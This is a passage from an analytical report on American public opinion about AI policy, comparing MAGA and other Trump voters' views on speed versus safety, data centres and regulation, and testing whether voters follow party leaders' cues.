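Americans do want their country to lead in AI. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public "broadly aligns with the White House's framing" of a competitive race. Pew Research Center (2026) found weaker support in a June survey of 3,488 adults. In that survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

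The people who care most about the AI race and the people who support Trump don't fully overlap. In RAND's survey, men and older people, who both lean towards Trump, rated American dominance higher. People with no more than a high school diploma rated it lower, yet in a September 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), voters without a college degree were more likely than graduates to approve of Trump's performance as president, by 42% to 34%.

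Respondents can easily agree that leadership in AI matters, so questions that make them weigh it against other concerns are more useful. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked one before Trump returned to office. Two-thirds of Americans, and the same share of Republicans, preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. The project reported that the prospect of China taking the lead weakened this support, but that rapid development was "still a minority position". The finding is more credible because the project was worried that limits would help China.

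Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) similarly found, in an April 2026 survey, that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but even with that trade-off in the question, more Republicans wanted it than opposed it.

Fear of foreign rivals can also be a reason to regulate. In ARI's May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 83% were very or somewhat concerned about adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments exploiting advanced AI to harm Americans. The same poll found that Republicans want Trump to negotiate with China on AI, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*. ARI campaigns for safeguards and chose these questions, but the point is sound, because a voter who regards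 AI as a weapon might want America to build it first and also want someone to check who can use it.

Republicans do seem to dislike international rules. Balara reported that in the May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. Advocates of rapid AI development could fairly cite this against a global treaty, but not against a domestic law.

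### The POLITICO Poll

The best evidence on Trump's core voters comes from The POLITICO Poll, because it separates his MAGA voters from the rest. Politico runs it with the research firm Public First. According to Particle.news' *Poll Finds MAGA-Non-MAGA Split in Trump’s 2024 Coalition as Approval Slips*, they surveyed 2,098 adults online in November 2025, and 55% of Trump's 2024 voters identified as MAGA while roughly 38% did not. The spring 2026 poll on AI used the same division.

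| View | MAGA Trump voters | Non-MAGA Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| The administration has done enough to ensure the US leads the world on AI | 55% | 43% |
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 42% | 51% |
| Prioritise safe, well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster | 42% | 54% |
| Prioritise speed to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 42% | 46% at most |

(Politico did not publish the last figure for non-MAGA voters. Since 54% chose safety, no more than 46% can have chosen speed, and some of those were probably unsure.)

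MAGA voters are the more favourable group on every item, as one would expect if they favoured rapid AI development, but their support for it falls short of a majority. The most favourable result in any poll that reports MAGA supporters separately is an even split, on a question that stated a drawback of each choice.

Combining the two groups gives an estimate for Trump's voters as a whole. If the November proportions still held in spring, MAGA voters made up about 59% of those who placed themselves in either group. About 47% of the combined group would then have chosen safety (0.59 × 42 + 0.41 × 54). At most about 44% would have chosen speed (0.59 × 42 + 0.41 × 46), a figure that assumes no non-MAGA voter was unsure. Safety was therefore probably ahead among Trump voters, but the lead was small enough that a slight change in wording or mood could reverse it.

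Some of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. If the spring sample was about as large as November's and three in ten adults were Trump voters, it included roughly 350 MAGA voters and 240 other Trump voters. The margin of error on a gap between the two groups would be about 8 points, or 10 after allowing for weighting. The 12-point gaps on safety and on leadership are therefore probably real, but the 9-point gap on jobs may not be.

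Politico reported the results on government's role for all Trump voters together. Among them, 13% wanted government to stay out, three in four chose strict regulations or broad principles, and roughly one in eight chose none of these. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that having no regulation is best.

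However, not all of the three in four oppose rapid development. Broad principles that companies work out for themselves might slow them down very little, and a White House official could endorse that option without changing any policy. Ball also said that Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down". Trump voters were evenly split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, at 42% each, and 16% did not know. Even if everyone who saw more risks wanted some government role, about 33 of the 75 percentage points would have to be voters who saw more benefits or did not know.

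### The Fox News polls

Fox News has asked about AI more often than most pollsters, and its method is stronger than that of the online polls. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly run the surveys. They draw about 1,000 registered voters at random from a voter file and contact them by phone or text, so people cannot volunteer to take part. The questions below come from five polls, which Fox News described in articles including Fox News (2026), Balara (2026), *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, and *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*.

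| Poll | Question | All voters | Republicans or MAGA supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful | A majority of Republicans careful |
| January 2026 | Pace of AI use | About 60% too fast, 6% too slow | Republicans less likely than Democrats to say too fast |
| January 2026 | Confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly | 36% | MAGA 57% |
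| April 2026 | Favourable opinion of AI | 43% | Republicans 53%, MAGA 57% |
| May 2026 | Protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation | 80% | Republicans 77% |
| June 2026 | Opposed to data centres in their area | 67% | Republicans under 60% |

Fox News's December question mentioned China, as Politico's did, but only two in ten voters chose rapid development. This is probably because Fox News mentioned no downside to caution, whereas Politico told respondents that safety might let China develop faster. Republicans, men, conservatives and voters aged 65 and over were the most likely to choose rapid development, but Balara reported majorities for caution "across the board".

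January's question about pace most directly tests whether voters want AI to advance faster. Only 6% said its use was moving too slowly, and another three in ten thought the pace was right. Since AI was already advancing quickly, a defender of the current policy could reasonably count both groups as supporters, but together they make up little more than a third. General worry was also rising. In December, Balara found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, and a later Fox News poll found 66% concerned.

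The result on the public interest is lopsided partly because of the question's wording. "Public interest" is an appealing phrase, and many people would say that a new medicine or a stronger economy is both innovative and in the public interest. The small gap between the parties matters more for the case about Trump's voters. Democrats (83%) were only 6 points above Republicans (77%), and a question that merely measured goodwill towards AI companies should have divided the parties more, given how differently they rated AI itself in April.

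The April poll supports one part of the argument about China. American competitiveness was the only area where more voters thought AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%). More thought it hurt than helped privacy, jobs, the national economy, daily life and their own lives. A campaign for faster development would do better to talk about competing with other countries than about jobs, where 56% expected harm and 21% expected help.

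### Optimism and trust

Republicans are more optimistic about AI than Democrats on most measures. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year, against 35% of Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, compared with 53% of Democrats. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 21% of Republicans were very or somewhat worried about losing work to AI, against 37% of Democrats. Part of that gap may be because a third of the Republicans were not working and so had no job to lose.

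This part of the case holds up, but it does not support the conclusion about regulation, because people can like a technology, use it at work and still want someone to inspect it. In the same Annenberg survey, a majority of Republicans thought government had done too little on AI.

Trust in Trump is harder to interpret. MAGA supporters, Republican men (55%) and very conservative voters (52%) were among the few groups in January in which more than half were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. Advocates of speed can read this as contentment with Trump's approach, but the question was about the government's ability to regulate properly, and voters who think it can do this well have less reason to object when it does. Overall confidence had hardly changed since 2023, when Joe Biden was president, which would fit each party's voters trusting the government more when their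 own side runs it.

Trump's supporters also trust him less on AI than on his presidency in general. In the September web poll *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. When asked about his policy, 30% of Republicans could not say what it was and 28% thought he put safety first. Any who approved of his handling of AI for that reason were not endorsing rapid development.

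In its poll, ARI told Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to test AI before release. Of those voters, 77% supported the plan, including 47% who supported it strongly, and 13% opposed it. Trump's name may have raised support for oversight, which is the opposite of the effect the industry needs, but the poll had no version of the question without his name.

Trump gets poor marks on AI outside his party. In September, 23% of Americans thought he had handled it well and 57% poorly, 7 points worse than in March, according to the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026). Polls disagree about which party voters trust more on AI. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence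 Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant advantage, and in April Fox News had found them ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. These results don't show what voters trusted either party to do.

### Data centres

Rapid AI development needs data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Most of Trump's core voters do not seem to want rapid development enough to accept one nearby. The UMass Poll found that Republicans opposed a data centre in their local community by 52% to 18%. The strongest MAGA supporters were the most receptive group, but they were still opposed by 42% to 25%, and the remaining third took neither side.

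Some of this opposition to data centres is not opposition to AI. When the UMass researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources and 15% mentioned land use and local disruption, while 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry. *Voters question whether AI's promise outweighs its risks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 71% of voters in September opposed data centres in their area, but 52% favoured them in remote places. The few supporters in the UMass survey cited local jobs and competition with China, so the race argument does persuade some people to accept a data centre.

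A conservative opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Blaming China won’t save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt* (2026), overstated Republican opposition when it described "supermajorities of both political parties" as united against data centres. The UMass figure is a bare majority for Republicans and a plurality for MAGA supporters.

### Populist attitudes are separate from MAGA identity

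Populist beliefs and support for Trump need separate measures, although commentators often treat the views of Trump's movement on AI as the populist view. Someone who believes that a self-serving elite runs the country has good reasons to worry about AI, because a few very rich people control the leading companies and make decisions that affect everyone's work, while ordinary people have no vote on what gets built. Trust in Trump should reduce that worry, because voters who think he is on the side of ordinary people can expect him to restrain the companies. Many MAGA voters presumably both distrust the elite and trust Trump.

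A simple model shows why this makes the polls hard to read. Let *C* be a voter's concern about AI, *P* the strength of their populist attitudes and *T* their trust in Trump:

*C* = *a* + *bP* − *cT*

where *a* is a baseline and *b* and *c* are positive. The difference in average concern between MAGA voters (M) and non-MAGA Trump voters (N) is then

*b*(*P*<sub>M</sub> − *P*<sub>N</sub>) − *c*(*T*<sub>M</sub> − *T*<sub>N</sub>).

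If MAGA voters score higher on both attitudes, the two affect their concern in opposite directions. A small difference in concern could then mean that neither attitude matters much, or that both matter a lot and nearly cancel out. Politico's 12-point gap on safety is consistent with either explanation.

The gap in trust is certainly large. In its September 2026 poll, Fox News found that 98% of MAGA Republicans approved of Trump's performance, against 53% of other Republicans, and that 66% and 10% respectively approved strongly. A difference of 45 points in approval thus goes with a difference of about 12 points on AI safety. Either trust in Trump has only a modest effect on views about AI, or something else, possibly populism, offsets part of it. (The comparison is approximate, since Fox News divided Republicans and Politico divided Trump voters.)

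MAGA voters are less clearly the more populist group while Trump is in office. Some may feel that their side now governs and that the elite has lost. The share of Republicans who identify as MAGA Republicans has also grown, from 38% in September 2022 to 62% in May 2026, according to Economist/YouGov polling cited by Brookings (2026). The newcomers may have joined out of loyalty to a president who controls the party, without particularly resenting elites.

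There is little direct evidence on how populist attitudes relate to views on AI. Politico and Fox News report results by party or MAGA identity, but not by how much people distrust elites. In the IFS survey, more people agreed than disagreed with a statement by Hawley that attacked a rich elite. But the statement was already about AI, so agreement with it cannot explain why someone worries about AI.

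The closest substitute is a June 2026 Fox News question about whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Voters named Big Tech by 52% to 47%, whereas in 2019 they had named government by 58% to 35%. Republicans were split, while very conservative voters named government by an 11-point margin. The change since 2019 suggests that distrust of powerful institutions now extends to the companies building AI, which would help the case for rules. But the question forces a choice, so a thoroughgoing populist, who distrusts both, could give either answer.

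In January, 52% of very conservative voters had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, yet five months later more of them feared big government than Big Tech. Their confidence may have been in Trump. The two results may also conflict only because of sampling error, since Fox News gives this group a margin of error of 7 points even in its larger September sample, and the margin on a lead is about twice that. Testing this properly would require asking a large sample of Republicans about elites, Trump and AI in the same survey, then comparing populists who trust Trump with populists who do not. If the reasoning above is right, those who do not trust him should be clearly more worried about AI and more willing to restrict the companies that build it.

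## The view that these opinions are shallow and will follow party leaders

A third reading of the polls is that most people have thought too little about AI policy to have firm views, and that Republicans will largely adopt their leaders' position once they learn what it is. The arguments for strict rules and for rapid development both assume that voters already hold the opinions they give in polls, but research on public opinion gives reasons to doubt this. If the third reading is right, neither side can rely on the current numbers.

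### How people answer questions they have not thought about

People often give different answers to the same survey question at different times, and trivial changes in a questionnaire can shift the results. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) explained both problems by dropping the assumption that people have a ready opinion on every subject. They argued that most people are conflicted over most political issues and answer with whatever ideas come to mind first. A Republican who hears a question about state AI laws might think of a news story about a chatbot and a teenager, or of competition with China, and the answer could depend on which came first.

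John Zaller developed this idea into the receive-accept-sample model. People who follow politics closely receive more political messages, and everyone accepts only some of those they receive. When polled, people give a rough average of the accepted ideas that come to mind most easily. According to Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Most conservatives can tell that a proposal to raise taxes comes from the left, but preemption is harder to place as left or right because it frees companies from rules and also takes power from the states.

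A party cue, meaning a signal of where a party's leaders stand, lets voters take a position without working it out themselves. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper about attitudes to immigration, cites earlier research finding that cues work best when an issue is complex or when people know little about it. AI seems to be both complex and poorly understood. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Given three explanations of how systems like ChatGPT operate, 24% of the control group picked the right one (prediction), compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

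### Evidence that voters follow politicians

Republicans might agree with Trump because they adopted his views, or they might support him because they already agreed. Gabriel Lenz, a political scientist, tried to separate these explanations by comparing people's views before and after events such as campaigns, wars and economic crises. According to Chicago Reference's summary of his book *Follow the Leader?*, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them, even when an issue became prominent. Often they chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's views. In YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, Lenz says he found this in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections. He also says many voters followed a politician without knowing the politician's or party's broader ideology.

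New Zealand's flag debate resembles AI policy because voters had views before party leaders took sides. A long-running survey included a question about changing the flag in 2013, before the referendum plan, and again in 2016, after the National Party's leader had backed a change and Labour's had opposed one. About three in ten party supporters moved towards their own party's position, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*. That is a large shift, but most supporters did not move, and a new flag affects voters much less than losing a job does.

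Trump's changes of position allowed a cleaner test. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) chose issues on which he had taken both liberal and conservative positions, including abortion, guns, health care and the minimum wage. This let them tell one group that he held the liberal position and another that he held the conservative one, without lying to either. A control group answered the same questions with no mention of him. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, the liberal version of one question told respondents that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour, then asked for their own view.

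Barber and Pope found that many Republicans moved toward Trump's stated position, whether it was liberal or conservative. If they had been following conservative principles, the liberal cue should have had little effect. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people with little political knowledge were the most likely to follow him. Most MAGA voters would fall into at least one of these groups, so the experiment suggests that their views on AI are among the easiest for Trump to change.

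A more recent experiment measured how much extra tax people would accept for a bill Trump endorsed. In October 2025, Politico and Public First asked 2,051 adults about hypothetical laws that would raise or lower their taxes. Only the endorsements varied, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025). The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra tax for a bill Trump endorsed, as Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* reports. The figure was $27 for a bill that other Republicans backed but Trump did not, according to the radio station WJBC. Harris voters would accept a similar amount, $61, for a bill that Democrats backed.

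These amounts probably overstate what people would pay, since respondents didn't actually have to pay anything. Respondents may also have taken Trump's endorsement as a sign that an unfamiliar law had other benefits. Relying on a leader in this way can be reasonable, but voters who do so can stop supporting a policy when the leader changes sides.

### Acquiescence and questions without a cost

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Some people agree to be polite and others to finish sooner. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people also make up answers on the spot because being asked a question implies that they ought to have one. Polls that ask whether respondents agree with a safety measure will therefore overstate support for it.

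The size of the error depends on how many people behave this way. Suppose a share *a* of respondents would agree with any statement, and a share *s* of everyone else sincerely supports the measure. The poll will then report agreement of

*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*.

In the Institute for Family Studies poll of September 2025, 88% of Trump voters agreed that families should be able to sue if an AI product contributed to harm to their child. If only 50% sincerely held that view, 76% of the other Trump voters polled must have agreed without sincerely holding it, which is implausible.

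A pollster could estimate *a* by reading the opposite statement to a random half of the sample. Someone who agrees with everything would agree with either version, so the two agreement rates would add up to 1 + *a*. The opposing statements about state AI rules from TechNet (68% agreed) and Toscano and Stone (62%) give a crude estimate of 30% for *a*, which is probably too high because the statements are not exact opposites. Even if *a* were 30%, sincere support for the right to sue would be about 83%, so acquiescence inflates the majority but there would still be one without it.

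A more serious problem is that the questions mention no drawbacks. Even people who never agree out of politeness may support a safety rule if the question brings only its benefits to mind. In December 2025, Demand Progress asked people which of two views on a bill to block state AI laws was closer to their own. Republicans opposed the bill by only 47% to 41%. A few weeks earlier, the Institute for Family Studies had asked simply whether people supported or opposed blocking state AI laws, and Trump voters were opposed by 43% to 25%. The groups and the questions differ, but the comparison suggests that presenting a case for blocking state laws moves more undecided conservatives to support it than to oppose it.

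Some support for restrictions does persist after people hear counterarguments. The University of Maryland gave people a briefing and arguments on both sides, which experts from each side had reviewed, before asking about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Seventy-five per cent of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favoured it. Because these respondents had heard the case against the ban, their answers deserve more weight than those of people who hadn't. But a ban on lethal weapons is easier to support than rules for commercial AI, and support among all respondents had fallen from 81% in 2024 to 74%.

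### Experiments on AI policy

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly attached a party label or the name of Trump or a religious leader to an AI policy and measured the effect on support. Nobody knows, then, how much these cues would change the views of Republicans or churchgoers. Demand Progress did mention that Trump and some congressional Republicans were behind the preemption bill, but only to Democrats, whom it asked what their own leaders should do.

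Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. They presented the statements as fictitious so that nobody would attribute them to a real politician. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A short text can therefore change some minds, but even after reading the optimistic statement, well over half still wanted intervention. Each statement also had more effect on people who started with the opposite view, so the messages brought opinions closer together. A message from Trump could push opinions further apart if Republicans accepted it and Democrats rejected it.

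Toscano and Stone did use party labels, but to study votes. They told each respondent that either the Republican or the Democratic candidate in their district held one of three positions, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The positions were: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, and speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, Republican-aligned voters said they were less likely to vote for a Republican candidate who wanted to limit state regulation. In Democratic states, Republican-aligned voters said they were more likely to vote for such a candidate.

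The result in Trump's strongest states is some evidence against the idea that his supporters follow their party, because a Republican label did not make preemption acceptable to them. But the candidate was an unnamed Republican, and in the tax experiment Trump's name influenced people far more than the names of other Republicans did. Toscano and Stone also caution that what people say about how they would change their vote should be taken with "a grain of salt".

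Another online experiment, scheduled for August to November 2026, first asks people what consequences they expect from AI and then randomly assigns them to reflect on one part of their identity, such as their economic identity. It measures how they divide $100 among four organisations and which policies they support. Its registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, describes no test of a leader's endorsement, so it also will not settle whether these opinions will follow party leaders.

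An experiment adapting Barber and Pope's method could settle whether these opinions follow party leaders. It could ask Republicans about testing AI models before release, a policy the Trump administration first opposed and later considered, so researchers could truthfully describe either position. One group would read about the proposal with no mention of the administration. A second would learn that the administration had considered it, a third that the administration had opposed it, and a fourth that the administration had opposed it but a prominent Republican disagreed. If support were much lower in the third group than in the first, the sceptics would be right about Trump's influence. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show how much a dissenting Republican weakens that influence.

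Each group would need about 390 people, or roughly 1,570 Republicans in all, to give the study an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Measuring the effect equally well among self-described evangelicals, who are about a quarter of adults, would require a national sample of around 6,500. The researchers could also ask participants in an earlier survey how important AI is to them, as *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* did for other issues.

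The pope's influence would be simpler to test. Toscano and Stone have already shown people his words without his name, and a second group could see the same words with his name. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) used a similar approach for immigration in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*. They played people speeches by Trump and Barack Obama and compared the effects with those of the same speeches read by an actor.

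### When voters might not follow

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later maintained that his model of survey answers was sound, but wrote that his book had understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. Conservatives' views on AI may be of this kind if they grow out of older beliefs about family and work. Toscano and Stone found that rules for AI companies were about as popular as age checks for pornography sites and removing smartphones from schools. Among parents who were registered voters, 39% worried about how technology was changing childhood and 38% about what AI would mean for their children's job prospects. These results fit with people applying old convictions to a new technology, but they do not show that such people would stay worried if Trump told them not to be.

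Direct experience could also protect an opinion from party influence, since a worker who has been replaced by software knows first-hand what AI can do. Only 2% of voters in the same survey, however, said they had already lost a job to AI. Strong MAGA supporters' opposition to local data centres, despite Trump's promotion of AI, is better evidence that a personal stake can outweigh loyalty, though answering a survey question about a possible data centre is different from living next to one.

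Disagreement among leaders is the best-documented condition that might weaken a cue about AI. POLITICO reported that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws, and that the administration had clashed with Utah Republicans over an AI safety bill. A Republican who favours state rules can therefore find a Republican leader who agrees. No experiment has shown how much such disagreement protects opinions about AI, and the tax experiment suggests that Trump would usually prevail over lesser-known figures.

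Many Republicans have also not received a clear cue to follow. In the September 2026 poll *Trump and AI*, fewer than half of Republicans said that Trump put innovation first. This makes the most encouraging evidence for supporters of regulation harder to interpret. Trump voters' opposition to preemption hardly changed between June and November 2025, even though the White House had endorsed preemption. Some of these voters may have rejected Trump's position, but others may never have heard it.

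Party signals on AI may become clearer. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They attribute the parties' early cooperation partly to the lack of established party cues, and find that this cooperation weakened as AI became tied to existing partisan disagreements. Democrats could send cues too. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology-policy think tank ITIF objects that Blue Rose Research used a poll to look for the AI messages that would most increase support for Democrats. If Democratic candidates adopt such messages, some Republicans may come to see AI regulation as a Democratic cause, whatever Trump says about it.

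## Whether Republicans and Democrats are moving apart

If voters take their views on AI from party leaders, Republicans and Democrats should grow further apart as those leaders state clearer positions. Checking this requires questions that pollsters have asked repeatedly in the same words. There are only a few of these, and fewer still have results broken down by party.

### Pew's question about daily life

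Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. Since November 2021 it has asked six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 result is slightly less comparable because that version of the question opened with a short definition of AI "computer programs".

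Overall concern about AI held steady while concern within each party shifted. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) put Republican concern at 50%, down 9 points from 2023, which implies 59% that year. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reported that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in 2021, which puts Republican concern in the mid-40s.

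| Pew survey | Republicans | Democrats | Who was more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | mid-40s | 31% | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| July–August 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by roughly the same amount among Republicans and Democrats. Joe Biden was president throughout, and ChatGPT came out midway. Cues from party leaders would normally push the two groups apart, so the simpler explanation is that the new technology worried people in both parties.

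Over the next two years, however, Republicans became less concerned and Democrats became more concerned, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the total. The timing fits people taking cues from their party, since Trump returned to office in January 2025 and promoted AI. But the surveys were taken in mid-2023 and mid-2025, so we can't tell exactly when the change happened. A party breakdown of Pew's August 2024 survey would help show whether Republican concern was already falling before the election.

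Which party seems to have moved more also depends on the starting year. Democrats have moved 20 points since 2021, compared with about 5 for Republicans, but Republicans have moved more since 2023.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the June 2026 total of 52% down by age, not by party, so readers can infer little about either party from it. If the parties are about equal in size, both could have been at 52%, or Republicans could have been at 46% and Democrats at 58%.

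Other polls from 2026 suggest that Democrats are now somewhat more worried. In early May, YouGov (2026) found 59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a pollster aligned with Democrats, reported that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful in October. The gap was smaller in the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, where 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the country to be negative. Pew's tie in 2025 may therefore reflect the point when Democrats' worry overtook Republicans', rather than a lasting agreement.

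### Confidence in the government and in companies

The parties disagree more when a question names the regulator. In March 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Democrats doubted the US rather than regulation itself, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to do it, compared with a third of Republicans.

Which party has less confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively depends on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. When the question was repeated in February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults. The survey also repeated a 2024 question about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The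 share of Republicans lacking confidence fell from 60% to 53%, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%.

Putting these changes beside the daily-life series separates general feelings about AI from judgements of the government.

| Pew measure | Change among Republicans | Change among Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2023 to 2025 | −9 | +5 |
| Little or no confidence in companies, 2024 to 2026 | −7 | +6 |
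| Little or no confidence in the US government, 2024 to 2026 | −9 | +20 |

Republicans moved by about the same amount on all three questions, so they seem to have warmed towards AI in general. Democrats moved by 5 or 6 points on the questions that didn't mention government and by 20 points on the one that did. Most of that 20-point shift therefore probably reflects their view of Trump's government rather than of AI. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly. Even with their own party running the government, 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI.

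Republicans may already have stopped warming to AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. This was the largest drop in any party group, though Republicans were still the most trusting.

A series of polls by RMG Research shows a similar pattern among registered voters overall. RMG asked whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America, and Napolitan News Service published the results without a party breakdown.

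| RMG survey | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 35% | 34% |
| July 2025 | 48% | 28% |
| March 2026 | 39% | 39% |

In Gallup's surveys, too, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's totals barely show this swing, perhaps because people whose views change only a little still choose "equally concerned and excited". If 2025 was an unusually good year for AI's reputation, Pew collected its latest published figures by party near the high point. Republican concern could have risen again since.

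### The polls of autumn 2026

The widest gap on a simple question about AI's progress comes from AP-NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Only 8% of all adults said it was developing too slowly.

The same respondents agreed on much of what government should do. Similar shares of each party said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. About eight in ten adults said this about human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans gave more importance than Democrats to economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm.

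Many Republicans therefore want AI kept under control but don't think it is developing too fast. Someone can hold both views by believing that control is possible at the present speed or that Trump will ensure it. Politics may also help explain the combination. Fortune reported that Trump had resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, while leaders of AI companies were calling for one. Republicans who had heard this knew their president's position on speed, but they had no similar cue on human control, because hardly any politician argues against it.

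Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. Most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and most wanted new regulations, according to the Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), says that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI. It also says that 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported limiting the construction of data centres. Fifty-seven per cent of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not treating the risks seriously enough.

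Navigator's October poll also found that 61% of Republicans favoured more regulation, along with 74% of Democrats and 56% of independents. Navigator is Democratic-aligned and has some interest in finding that regulation is popular, but the match with Reuters/Ipsos makes its result more credible. In Annenberg's summer wave, a similar 58% of Republicans said government had done too little.

Support for more regulation among all Americans in Navigator's polls rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Navigator does not say which party's supporters moved, so the gap between the parties could have widened or stayed the same. For example, if Republicans make up about two-fifths of the sample and their support did not change, a 10-point rise among everyone else would account for the increase.

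Neither party has yet gained a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% said neither could do a good job. Navigator Research had found a similar split in December 2025, with 23% choosing Democrats and 25% choosing Republicans. Voters who don't associate an issue with either party have less reason to treat their position on it as a matter of party loyalty.

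### Why some polls find almost no gap and others 22 points

All of the polls below come from 2026, but their party gaps range from 5 points to 65.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, late May | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Fox News, May | Put the public interest ahead of innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
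| YouGov, early May | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov, July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
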